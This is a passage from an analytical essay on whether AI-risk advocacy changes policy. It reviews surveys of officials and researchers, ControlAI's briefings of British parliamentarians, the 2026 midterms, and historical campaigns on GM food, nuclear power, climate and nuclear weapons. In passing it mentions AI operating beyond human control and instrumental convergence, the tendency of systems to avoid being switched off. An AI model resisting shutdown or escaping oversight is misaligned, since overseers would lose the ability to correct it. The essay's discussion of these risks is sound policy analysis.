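The obvious explanation for the 18-point rise in support for regulation is the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys, though Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences. If a group had spent that year briefing local officials and had surveyed them before and after, it could have credited its briefings with the whole rise.

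Democrats and Republicans in these surveys largely agreed about AI's likely effects but disagreed more about what government should do. If this also holds for AGI, an advocate could perhaps give both parties the same warning but would lose some Republicans' support when proposing a remedy. Many officials could have benefited from briefings, since 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI and only 30% felt adequately informed. However, 57% thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, so many had little reason to learn about it.

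Surveys of Congress are less helpful. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of aides wanted a combination of federal and state rules. In the April edition of Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 11% of respondents thought the current Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework. These questions are about who should regulate AI and whether a bill will pass, not whether AI could escape human control.

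A few members have spoken publicly about that. *What Washington says about AGI*, a collection of such statements, quotes Representative Ted Lieu as saying that AI could "destroy the world, literally". Representative Don Beyer, who is studying for a master's degree in machine learning, says he doesn't want to be calmed down by people who don't take the risk seriously. Lieu and Beyer know far more about computing than most of their colleagues, so their views are a poor guide to those of Congress as a whole. Counting public statements would also miss members who speak only in private, like those Soares described.

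*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026) reports a survey of 111 national security professionals by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Respondents included former under secretaries and retired military commanders. Their median best guess was that AGI would arrive by 2032. Within ten years, 33% expected AI to operate beyond human control with no way to regain it, and 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing ten million people or more.

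Karnofsky most fears pushing this audience into a race, but the survey is somewhat reassuring. Many respondents had clearly heard of both AGI and its dangers, so they would learn little from another briefing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global leadership in AI. Asking about tolerable risk comes much closer to asking what officials want done than asking about worry does, but the answers don't show that they would slow down if they thought China would not.

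The survey has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and people willing to answer 70 questions about AI probably think about it more than their colleagues do. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the work. The Institute for Security and Technology's own descriptions of the findings also vary in strength. In its *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Tkeshelashvili says respondents are "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, but only a third of them expected this.

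### Briefings in the British Parliament

The most detailed account of briefing lawmakers about extinction comes from ControlAI, a group campaigning to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, describes 140 introductory meetings between September 2024 and February 2026. A parliamentarian attended 126 of them in person, and the rest were with staff only. Of the 140 meetings, 42% were with members of the House of Commons, 35% with members of the House of Lords, and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

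ControlAI asked each parliamentarian to support a short public statement. The statement notes that Nobel laureates, scientists and heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction a global priority, and says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. Supporters ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

When García Martínez first showed the statement to several MPs and aides, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza, reports that by 5 May 2026 it had 125 supporters from several parties, 93 of them in Westminster. This shows that more than a hundred politicians will put their names to such a warning despite the risk of ridicule. It doesn't show that the word helped, since ControlAI had no version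 of the statement without it for comparison.

Supporting the statement is also a smaller commitment than it may appear. Its first sentence is a summary of what other people have said about extinction, and its request is for the government to do something it had already promised. A politician who thinks extinction very unlikely could sign it honestly. ControlAI now argues for a ban on superintelligence, which is not mentioned in the statement, so the 125 supporters cannot be assumed to support one.

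lgonza calculates that about 48.5% of politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed after a meeting. That is a high rate, but politicians who agree to a meeting about extinction are presumably more open to the subject than those who decline. Fewer than one in ten of all British parliamentarians have signed. The rate also implies that 160 meetings would have produced at most about 78 signatures, so more than a third of the supporters apparently signed without a briefing, for example after an email. lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to the 10,000 or more emails that constituents sent through ControlAI's website.

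García Martínez believes that support began to spread by itself once 40 to 50 parliamentarians had signed, because they introduced colleagues and made the subject seem safer. The signature counts do not show this acceleration. The campaign passed 100 supporters around December 2025, about a year after it began, and added roughly 25 more in the next five months, so the average rate fell from about eight a month to about five. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) still put the total at "more than 125". Growth may have slowed because ControlAI's staff moved on to other work. In March a group of MPs had proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* describes a bill that ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, though bills of this type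 rarely become law.

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to judge whether 125 is impressive, and concluded that its speed was at or near the top. They declare a conflict of interest, as they belong to a community that ControlAI staff helped found. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, gained about 45 parliamentarians a year, half of ControlAI's pace. But the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months, while ControlAI had fewer than 50 MPs after 16 months. lgonza fairly points out that the People's Pledge had a popular cause and a sympathetic press, whereas few politicians had heard of superintelligence. The campaigns differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of ControlAI's method.

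It also can't show what Parliament would have done without ControlAI. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says the group sparked two debates in the House of Lords, and it may well have. But García Martínez acknowledges that sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development were making parliamentarians more interested at the same time. Over roughly the same period, ministers also held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, by lgonza's count, compared with about one with ControlAI.

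These accounts are case reports, which are useful for showing what can happen and suggesting ideas. For example, García Martínez observed that a politician's party mattered less in meetings than a background in computing or experience with environmental problems. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what he or she could do about the problem, and García Martínez now raises practical steps earlier. This change fits research on health warnings, although one conversation can't confirm that it helps.

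A comparison group would show how much of the change the briefings caused. Suppose ControlAI took 400 parliamentarians it had never contacted and randomly chose 200 to approach this year. A year later, 60 of those 200 have spoken about superintelligence in Parliament, as have 20 of the 200 it did not approach. About 40 of the 60 would then have spoken because ControlAI approached them. Parliament publishes its debates, so the speakers could be counted without a survey. The comparison should include all 200 people ControlAI approached, even those who refused a meeting, because leaving them out would again favour politicians who were already interested.

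In a trial on ordinary legislation, Adam Zelizer randomly chose which state legislators would receive research about pending bills (*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, 2018). Legislators became more likely to cosponsor a bill after a briefing on it, and so did the colleagues who shared their offices, according to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*.

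A design like this can also make up for the small number of lawmakers. With 75 legislators and 16 bills, there are 1,200 legislator-bill pairs. If researchers brief each legislator on four bills chosen at random, they can compare the 300 pairs with a briefing to the 900 without one. Each legislator's answers are related, so the pairs are less informative than 1,200 separate people would be, but much more informative than a single answer from each of the 75 legislators. Advocates could use this design to compare specific proposals, such as compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. It would work less well for a general warning about extinction, which might change a legislator's view of every AI bill.

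### Mayors who adopted a policy after hearing the evidence

A cosponsored bill may never become law, but a trial in Brazil followed officials through to a change in policy. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied 1,818 mayors who attended a national convention in 2016. They invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on raising tax revenue and did not invite the other 937.

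The session dealt only with sending residents a letter to remind them to pay their taxes. A local presenter explained how such letters work, described trials in which they had increased payment, and gave each mayor a short printed summary. Of the mayors invited, 37.9% came.

Interviewers phoned the mayors and their tax officials 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited. About 32% of municipalities in the control group were using reminders. Hjort and colleagues estimate that attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points.

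Hjort and colleagues compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they hadn't, which preserves the random assignment. Comparing mayors who came with those who didn't would have been misleading, because those who came were younger and better educated. They attributed the whole gap between the invited and uninvited groups, about 4 points, to the 38% who attended, which gives an effect of 10 points on attendees. This is reasonable if an invitation had no effect on mayors who stayed away, but some of those mayors later received a link to the summary by email.

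The estimate has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points, and the result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Other findings make it more believable. Tax officials, who had less reason to flatter the researchers, reported about the same increase as the mayors did. The officials' beliefs about the letters had also become more accurate, so the information seems to have spread from the mayors to their staff.

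In a related experiment, Hjort and colleagues showed Brazilian officials the results of studies on early childhood programmes. On average, the officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 to see a study's results, and they valued large studies more than small ones. Most moved their estimates towards what the study had found, though about a quarter did not change them. The officials showed little sign of accepting only the evidence that suited them.

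This is encouraging for AGI because ignorance was an obstacle, and a single session changed what some governments did more than a year later. That supports CeSIA's case for briefing policymakers. But almost everything else about the reminder letters favoured their adoption. They were cheap and uncontroversial, they brought in money that mayors wanted, they didn't need a legislature's approval, and several trials had shown that they worked. A treaty to halt AGI would be expensive and bitterly disputed, no official could adopt it alone, and nobody can run a trial to show that it prevents extinction.

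Some AI policies are closer to the reminder letters in the Brazilian study. García Martínez quotes an advocate who visited at least five congressional offices in December 2024 where staff were very surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. A short briefing might be enough when an official already agrees with a policy's aim but doesn't know about a gap in the law. The Brazilian result gives much less reason for optimism when the obstacle is cost, lobbying or fear of China.

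### Which texts AI researchers like

AI researchers matter as an audience because they build the technology and because politicians and journalists ask them whether to worry. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* (2022), Vael Gates and Collin Burns describe a pilot study of which introductions to AI safety appealed to 28 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Participants read essays and watched a talk, then rated each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

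Participants preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers. They ranked a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt first, followed by a talk by Gates and an essay by Samuel Bowman. Texts by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith ranked lowest, although Gates and Burns say that both are popular among effective altruists. Participants complained about philosophical arguments, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence.

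Most of the Steinhardt series is not about AI risk, as readers of the study noticed, so its popularity with participants may not be a good reason to send it to researchers. Its main theme is that AI systems can change in kind as they grow, and it contains little about alignment. Participants may have liked it because they could agree with it without accepting anything controversial, as with the music decoy in the AI Impacts survey. One commenter suggested asking participants how much the text had changed their minds, instead of whether they agreed with it.

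Another commenter suspected that participants were responding to the authors' reputations. Researchers could test this by putting different authors' names on the same essay. They would need permission from the people named and would have to tell participants the truth afterwards.

### Whether reading changes experts' minds

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) measured participants' opinions before and after a reading. P(doom) is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of conference papers, and 111 took part. About two thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

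Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Each then read one of four short texts, chosen at random:

- an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook;
- Bill Joy's warning about dangerous technologies, which is mostly not about AI;
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner;
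- for the control group, a magazine article about preventing malicious uses of AI, with no mention of AGI.

They rated the nine statements again afterwards. Concern rose slightly overall, but neither the rise nor the differences between the texts were statistically significant. Readers found Russell's text the most plausible. Field suggests that experts hold stable worldviews that a short reading does not change. The self-described experts at the Harvard event did not raise their estimates either.

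However, the experiment was too small to show that experts are hard to persuade. Only 87 people reached the last part, or about 22 per text. With groups of that size, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 SD or more in final answers, and few short texts have even half that effect on anyone. Field could gain some precision by using each person's earlier answers, but probably not enough to detect an effect of typical size. The control article was about the misuse of AI, so it may also have made people more concerned.

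Field also asked respondents how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it at least fairly well. (The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) Another idea was scalable oversight, methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

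Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it, so communicators should start by explaining the basic concepts. That might be right, but the causation could run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. The sample also makes the link look stronger, because most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme in which Field did the study, and they already knew the vocabulary and worried about the risk. Even with them included, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, which means that familiarity with the concept accounts for about 5% of the variation in those answers.

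People who agree with a general statement may also have doubts about it. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of participants must have agreed with both. Someone can consistently think a risk is exaggerated but still worth some attention. However, an advocate who quotes only the 77% gives a misleading picture of expert opinion. The answers may also be out of date. In this sample, 42% said AGI was too far away to worry about, and Field warns that results from even a few years earlier may no longer hold.

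The familiarity explanation could be tested directly by teaching the concepts to a random half of a large group and comparing the two halves' opinions several months later. Getting hundreds of researchers to answer a second survey would be hard, but their publications could be tracked instead. An organiser could offer a technical tutorial on AI safety to a random half of the authors at a major conference, then count how many in each half published safety research over the next two years. This count would miss researchers who changed their minds without changing their work, but it would include people who never answer surveys.

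## Political records and past campaigns: whether public concern changes policy

Most outreach relies on worried voters to make politicians act, which is slower than winning over one official in a briefing. No experiment can directly test whether this works, because nobody can make one country worried and keep a similar one calm. The evidence comes from political records instead. Records on AI cover less than ten years, so older campaigns against technologies that frightened people are also useful.

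### Who leads whom on AI

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether Congress talks more about AI when the public does. Schiff collected 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019, then used keyword lists to identify messages about innovation and the economy, ethics, or competition between countries.

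The table shows how many more messages Congress posted in weeks when public posts rose by one standard deviation.

| Subject of the posts | Extra congressional posts a week | Increase over the average | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 1.49 | 22% | 0.003 |
| Innovation and the economy | 0.46 | 20% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13% | 0.15 |
| International competition | 0.03 | 4% | 0.73 |

These figures compare posts from the same week, so they can't show which group posted first. Schiff therefore used vector autoregression, which predicts each group's posts from what all three groups published in the previous two weeks. The public leads Congress if its earlier posts improve the prediction for Congress, but not vice versa. Schiff found this pattern for AI in general and for the economic frame. Public attention accounted for 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI.

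But the public can discuss an issue before Congress does without influencing Congress. If a company releases an impressive chatbot on a Monday, enthusiasts might post about it that day, while a senator's staff take a week to draft and approve a statement. The public would move first in the data even if nobody in the senator's office had read the posts. Including newspaper coverage in the analysis partly addresses this problem, since big news should appear there too, but Schiff warns against reading the results as firmly causal.

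Schiff concludes that the public influences Congress only when it discusses AI's economic side, but this claim is stronger than the estimates justify. The estimates for ethics and for the economy each have a margin of error of roughly 0.4 posts a week, so the true effects could be equal. The effect for competition is more clearly close to zero, and Schiff suggests that politicians may rely on military and foreign policy experts for that subject.

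Over the three years, the share of Congress's messages about AI that concerned ethics grew from almost none to about half, while the share among public messages rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Journalists, academics and campaign groups are more likely sources of the growth in Congress than the public, which gives some support to people who prefer to work quietly with experts and officials.

Schiff's study measured the public by counting people who used the hashtag #AI before ChatGPT existed, many of whom probably worked in technology. It had no separate category for loss of control, and it measured politicians' posts rather than their votes. Schiff also cites an earlier study of 100 policy topics, by Pablo Barberá and colleagues, which found that Congress did not follow the general public's lead. AI may be an exception, or the two studies may have measured the public differently.

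### How AI began to divide the parties

Campaigners hope to keep AGI from becoming one party's cause, and early state laws gave them some reason for optimism. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and traced the histories of four AI bills. In the survey, 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no clear difference between the parties. Similar shares of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern.

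The Democrats and Republicans surveyed disagreed about what to do. Formal government regulation had the support of 67% of the Democrats, compared with 38% of the Republicans. Similarly, 65% of the Democrats thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits, but only 29% of the Republicans did.

State bills on AI show how such disagreements emerge. In 2019, Idaho considered a bill on software that helps judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and some Republicans objected. The Republican sponsor then dropped a requirement to prove that the software was free of bias but kept a requirement to let the public inspect it, and the bill passed unanimously. That year, Illinois legislators from both parties voted to make employers tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years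 later, some Republicans opposed an amendment requiring certain employers to report applicants' race.

Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can trigger a partisan split: how supporters define the problem, which policy they propose, who speaks for it, and which existing political dispute it becomes part of. Two Colorado bills illustrate the third and fourth. The 2021 bill on AI in insurance set insurers against civil rights and consumer groups. No academics testified, and it passed on a party-line vote. A year later, a bill on facial recognition covered both schools and police. Six academics supported it, only two opponents came from the industry, and several Republicans voted for it.

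A warning about AGI should do fairly well on the first of these points, because neither party has an established position on losing control of AI. The proposed remedies are more likely to meet resistance. A licensing agency, for example, would raise the old argument about the size of government, and conservatives in Engagious' focus groups already mistrusted bureaucracy.

These are plausible lessons from thin evidence. Only about 2% of the legislators invited to the survey took part, and Colorado's two bills differed in too many ways to tell which difference won Republican support. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that became law, so they could not observe cases where partisan hostility stopped a bill from passing.

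Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports ratings of every member of Congress from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (enthusiastic), based on votes and public statements. In late 2026 the parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Republican and Democratic voters have diverged more in their worry about extinction than members of Congress have on safety, so the agreement in Congress may not last.

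### What the 2026 midterms decided

In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, describes AI as a newly prominent issue in the campaign. According to WilmerHale, candidates from both parties talked about lost jobs, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's safety around chatbots. Jobs and children had also been the most effective themes in Trippenbach and co-authors' message test a year earlier.

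AI was still probably not the reason most people voted as they did. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis for Transformer, Hashim (2026) concludes that AI did not seem to decide votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, however, attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology.

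Polls appear to support both views. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) reports the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan as saying that only 1% of voters in his firm's survey named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest of all the options. Yet an NBC exit poll cited in *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) found that 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. A voter who chose a candidate because of high prices, and who blamed data centres for part of the electricity bill, could truthfully have named prices in the first poll and called AI and data centres a major factor in the second. As in the experiments on extinction, people say that an issue matters a great deal but do not rank it above others when they have to choose.

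When AI was on the ballot by itself, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures. These votes could slow AI development, even though few of them were about AGI. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. However, companies could build elsewhere, and a local ban does not make the remaining systems safer.

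Some of the post-election evidence is weaker than it sounds. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were AI "boosters", but this means little without knowing the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. Gage reports that two populist campaign groups opposed 11 candidates over AI and all 11 lost. In a Democratic landslide, the groups could have achieved that result by targeting vulnerable Republicans, even if their advertisements had no effect.

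The election may change AI policy considerably even though, on Hashim's account, voters put Democrats in power mainly for other reasons. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill early in 2027 with tough safety standards and compulsory testing of the most powerful models. With 56 Democratic senators, the bill would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump would still have to sign it. If it passes, public concern would have helped by persuading candidates to make AI a priority before they won, but campaigners will be tempted to give public fear of AI more credit than that.

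A president can also act against public opinion. In 2025, months after the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws, Trump ordered federal officials to challenge those laws. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* describes the order as a challenge to voters in both Democratic and Republican states.

### Genetically modified food

The 2022 essay examined how the public had influenced policy on genetically modified food without the support of an expert consensus. In Europe, campaigners told shoppers that the food was unnatural and poorly tested, and that an American company, Monsanto, was imposing it on them. The timing helped the campaigners, because modified soya began arriving in 1996, months after the British government admitted that people had probably died from eating cattle with "mad cow disease", having long insisted that beef was safe.

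The campaign against genetically modified food changed business and law. In 1998 and 1999, British supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own-brand products. In June 1999, five European governments said they would block new approvals, and the European Union approved no new modified crops or foods between late 1998 and 2004.

The best evidence that public concern mattered comes from a comparison with the United States, where shops sold the same genetically modified foods with little protest. In a 1999 *Science* paper, George Gaskell and colleagues found that Europeans knew at least as much basic biology as Americans but trusted food regulators less, so ignorance alone doesn't explain European opposition. The sociologist Rachel Schurman argued in 2004 that the structure of the food industry also mattered, because a few supermarket chains sold most of Europe's food, each feared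 losing customers to the others, and changing an ingredient was fairly cheap.

Most scientists disagreed with the campaigners. In a 2015 Pew survey, 88% of members of America's largest scientific society said that genetically modified food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. The opposition may also have done harm outside Europe. In 2002, during a food crisis, Zambia rejected American maize because some of it was genetically modified. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg has argued that European attitudes encouraged African governments to take such positions. Public pressure can defeat a wealthy industry, but its success isn't evidence that the resulting policy is good.

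AGI differs from modified food in two important ways. A shopper could refuse modified soya and eat something very similar, whereas people who give up an AI system may lose a tool they find useful. Europe could also keep modified food out of its own shops whatever American farmers planted, but a European ban on AGI would not protect Europeans from a system built in California or Shanghai. However, people who worry about AGI have far more expert support than opponents of modified food did.

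### Nuclear power

Fear of nuclear power helps to explain why people come to fear some technologies and not others. The psychologist Paul Slovic summarised years of research on this question in *Science* in 1987. In one study, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. Experts ranked X-rays seventh, while League members ranked them 22nd.

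Slovic found that people judged a danger by more than the number of deaths it caused. They were most afraid of risks that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic and involuntary, and were also wary of risks that were new or impossible to see. AGI seems to have all of these features, so his findings suggest that people would fear it. But many people use a chatbot every day by choice, and that familiarity may make even a much more powerful system seem less threatening.

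Austria's 1978 referendum on nuclear power is one of the clearest examples of a link between public opinion and policy. Opponents of nuclear power had warned of meltdowns, cancer and waste that would stay dangerous for thousands of years. In the referendum, 50.5% of voters rejected the country's first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf. The station was already built, but it never opened.

Germany's parliament voted to extend the lives of its nuclear reactors in autumn 2010. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended the extension within days and ordered the oldest reactors to shut down temporarily. Two weeks later the Greens did well enough in Baden-Württemberg's state election to lead its government, ending 58 years of rule by Merkel's party. In June parliament voted to close every reactor by 2022, and the last three closed in April 2023.

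The accident had not made German reactors any more dangerous, so the reversal is hard to explain without politics. Germany had had a strong anti-nuclear movement since the 1970s, a party that grew partly out of that movement, and an earlier law to phase out nuclear power. Britain continued with its plans for new reactors after the same accident, so the warning alone did not produce Germany's reversal. This suggests that campaigners can do their most useful work before a crisis, by preparing organisations and policies that politicians can turn to when one comes.

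It is easy to give protest too much credit for the decline of nuclear construction in the United States. Orders for new reactors had collapsed before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which many people think ended construction. They collapsed because costs and interest rates were rising and electricity demand was growing more slowly than utilities had expected. The utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. The accident did frighten the country, and that fear contributed to the decline by leading to stricter rules and longer delays, which made each plant more expensive.

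Institutions also affected how much protesters achieved. In a 1986 comparison of anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany, the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt argued that similar movements had different effects because some governments were more open to outside pressure. American opponents could delay a plant for years through hearings and lawsuits. French opponents had few such options, and their government built dozens of reactors despite large protests.

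As with modified food, a successful campaign could do harm. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's nuclear phase-out had caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution, because power stations burning fossil fuels replaced much of the lost electricity. Campaigners on AI would be wise to ask what companies or governments would do instead if the campaign succeeded.

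Data centres, like nuclear plants, are large and stay in one place, and neighbours can organise against them. The comparison works less well for AGI. A nuclear accident can alarm the world into changing policy and leave nearly everyone alive to do it. AI incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face may also prompt such a change, but a catastrophic loss of control might leave no opportunity to learn from it.

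### Climate change

Climate campaigners made nearly everyone aware of climate change, and they had much stronger scientific agreement behind them than people who warn about AGI do. But as awareness grew, Democrats and Republicans came to disagree more about the issue. In the late 1990s, about half of each group told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, around three quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans.

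Robert Brulle and colleagues (2012) examined several possible influences on American concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010. Politicians' statements and votes had a large effect, as did the state of the economy, while efforts to give the public scientific information had hardly any. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula later analysed decades of news coverage of the issue and found that Democratic politicians appeared more often than Republican sceptics. They argue that Republican voters turned against the issue largely in reaction to hearing about it from Democrats.

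Both studies used trends over time, so they have the same weakness as Schiff's. Something else, such as growing hostility between the parties on almost every subject, could have influenced both opinion and political statements. Still, the findings fit what Jacobson and colleagues saw in state legislatures, and they give campaigners a reason to find prominent Republicans who will warn about AGI.

Former Vice President Al Gore's 2006 documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* seems to have led some people to act on climate change, but only briefly. The economist Grant Jacobsen compared areas within ten miles of a cinema that showed the film with areas farther away. In the two months after its release, purchases of carbon offsets, which people buy to compensate for their emissions, rose by 50% in the nearby areas relative to the others. This is better evidence than ticket sales or view counts because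 it links exposure to something people paid for. Few of the buyers seem to have bought offsets again a year later.

In 2010 a bill to cap American carbon emissions failed in the Senate. In a 2013 report, the political scientist Theda Skocpol blamed the strategy of the environmental groups that supported it. She argued that they had negotiated with companies and lawmakers in Washington but had not built a movement that could reward or punish legislators at home. The recession and the Senate's rules may also explain the defeat, so it does not show that a movement would have won, but it does count against the idea that private negotiation is always the safer choice.

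Congress finally passed a major climate law in 2022, without a single Republican vote. In 2025, a Republican Congress cut short many of the law's tax credits for clean energy. Partisan division had delayed the policy, and it also left the policy exposed when power changed hands. If Democrats pass a strong AI law in 2027 with only a few Republican votes, it could face the same danger.

Climate policy threatened an old industry that employed people in many Republican states, and it could raise the price of petrol and heating. AI companies employ fewer people, and many Republican voters dislike them, so the parties may have less reason to divide over AI. But the climate warms gradually, which gives governments many chances to correct a weak policy, while they might have only a few years to agree on a policy for AGI.

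### *The Day After* and the nuclear freeze

Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison in scale, because campaigners warned that they could end civilisation. In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying them. Her proposal, known as the Freeze, was simple enough to fit on a ballot paper. In June 1982 up to a million people marched in New York, and that November voters approved the Freeze in eight of the nine states that voted on it. The campaign told people about a horrifying danger and gave them something specific to support, an approach broadly in line with research on health warnings.

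On 20 November 1983, around 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* credits the film with changing public opinion and policy on nuclear weapons.

William Adams and colleagues surveyed Americans just before and just after the broadcast and found hardly any change in their political views. The film had caused a national argument for weeks beforehand, so some people may have changed their minds before the first survey. Many others already feared nuclear war and wanted a freeze, so the film could not persuade them of much, although it may have made them think about the subject more.

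The evidence on whether *The Day After* changed policy depends heavily on one viewer, President Reagan. He saw the film in October 1983 and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". In January 1984 he gave a much more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, and in 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. According to a popular story, the White House sent the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram crediting him with a part in this, but Meyer later said that no such telegram existed.

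Reagan could also have taken the film as an argument for the weapons policy he already had. He wrote in his diary that America had to do everything it could "to have a deterrent" and to prevent nuclear war. Two days after the broadcast, West Germany's parliament confirmed that it would accept new American missiles, despite years of huge protests.

Nobody can separate the film's effect on Reagan from the effects of his existing views and other events around that time. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. In November, Soviet officials appear to have feared that a NATO exercise called Able Archer was cover for a real attack, and Reagan later learned of their alarm. The political scientist Beth Fischer has argued that these events, the film and a Pentagon briefing on plans for nuclear war changed Reagan's approach before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Some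 historians instead give most of the credit to Gorbachev, or point out that Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years.

There is better evidence that the Freeze influenced policy, though the government never adopted its proposal. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argued in a 1998 book that public pressure helped bring the Reagan administration into arms talks. The timing is consistent with his argument, since Reagan proposed new talks in May 1982, while support for the Freeze was growing and more than a year before the film came out. The historian Lawrence Wittner, who studied anti-nuclear movements around the world, also credits them with restraining governments.

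David Meyer was gloomier in his 1990 history of the Freeze campaign. He argued that politicians absorbed the campaign's support by adopting its language, without accepting its demand. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a Freeze resolution weakened by amendments, and in the same month it voted to fund tests of the new MX missile. The next year, Reagan won 49 states against an opponent who backed the Freeze. Campaigners for a pause on AI could likewise win over a large majority and get a resolution through a legislature without stopping companies from building AI.

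Public concern is harder to turn into policy on AGI than on nuclear weapons. Everyone knew what a nuclear weapon could do, because two had destroyed cities, and having more of them did not make ordinary people richer. AI companies can promise medical advances and economic growth from the same research that creates the danger. Governments could also count many missiles from satellites, but would find it harder to check what a rival was training inside a data centre.

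### The campaigns that nobody remembers

These campaigns are a biased sample because all of them were famous enough for historians to study. People remember and study campaigns that seem to have worked, along with a few spectacular failures, and forget most of the rest. Trippenbach and co-authors, for example, support their case for media campaigns with five films they consider successful, including *The Day After* and *An Inconvenient Truth*, but name none that went unnoticed. They also mention that researchers have credited nearly 300 American interest groups with some effect on policy since 1945, but we can't tell how often such groups succeed without knowing how many tried.

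Suppose 100 campaigns each worry a large part of the public, and 20 of them win a new law. Historians study 18 of the 20 winners but only 8 of the 80 losers. Someone who reads all their work will find that 18 of 26 campaigns, or 69%, succeeded, when the true success rate was 20%.

Leaving out failed campaigns also distorts explanations of why others succeeded. If most successful and most failed campaigns held big marches, the marches may have made no difference, but a study of only the successes would make them look like a good strategy.

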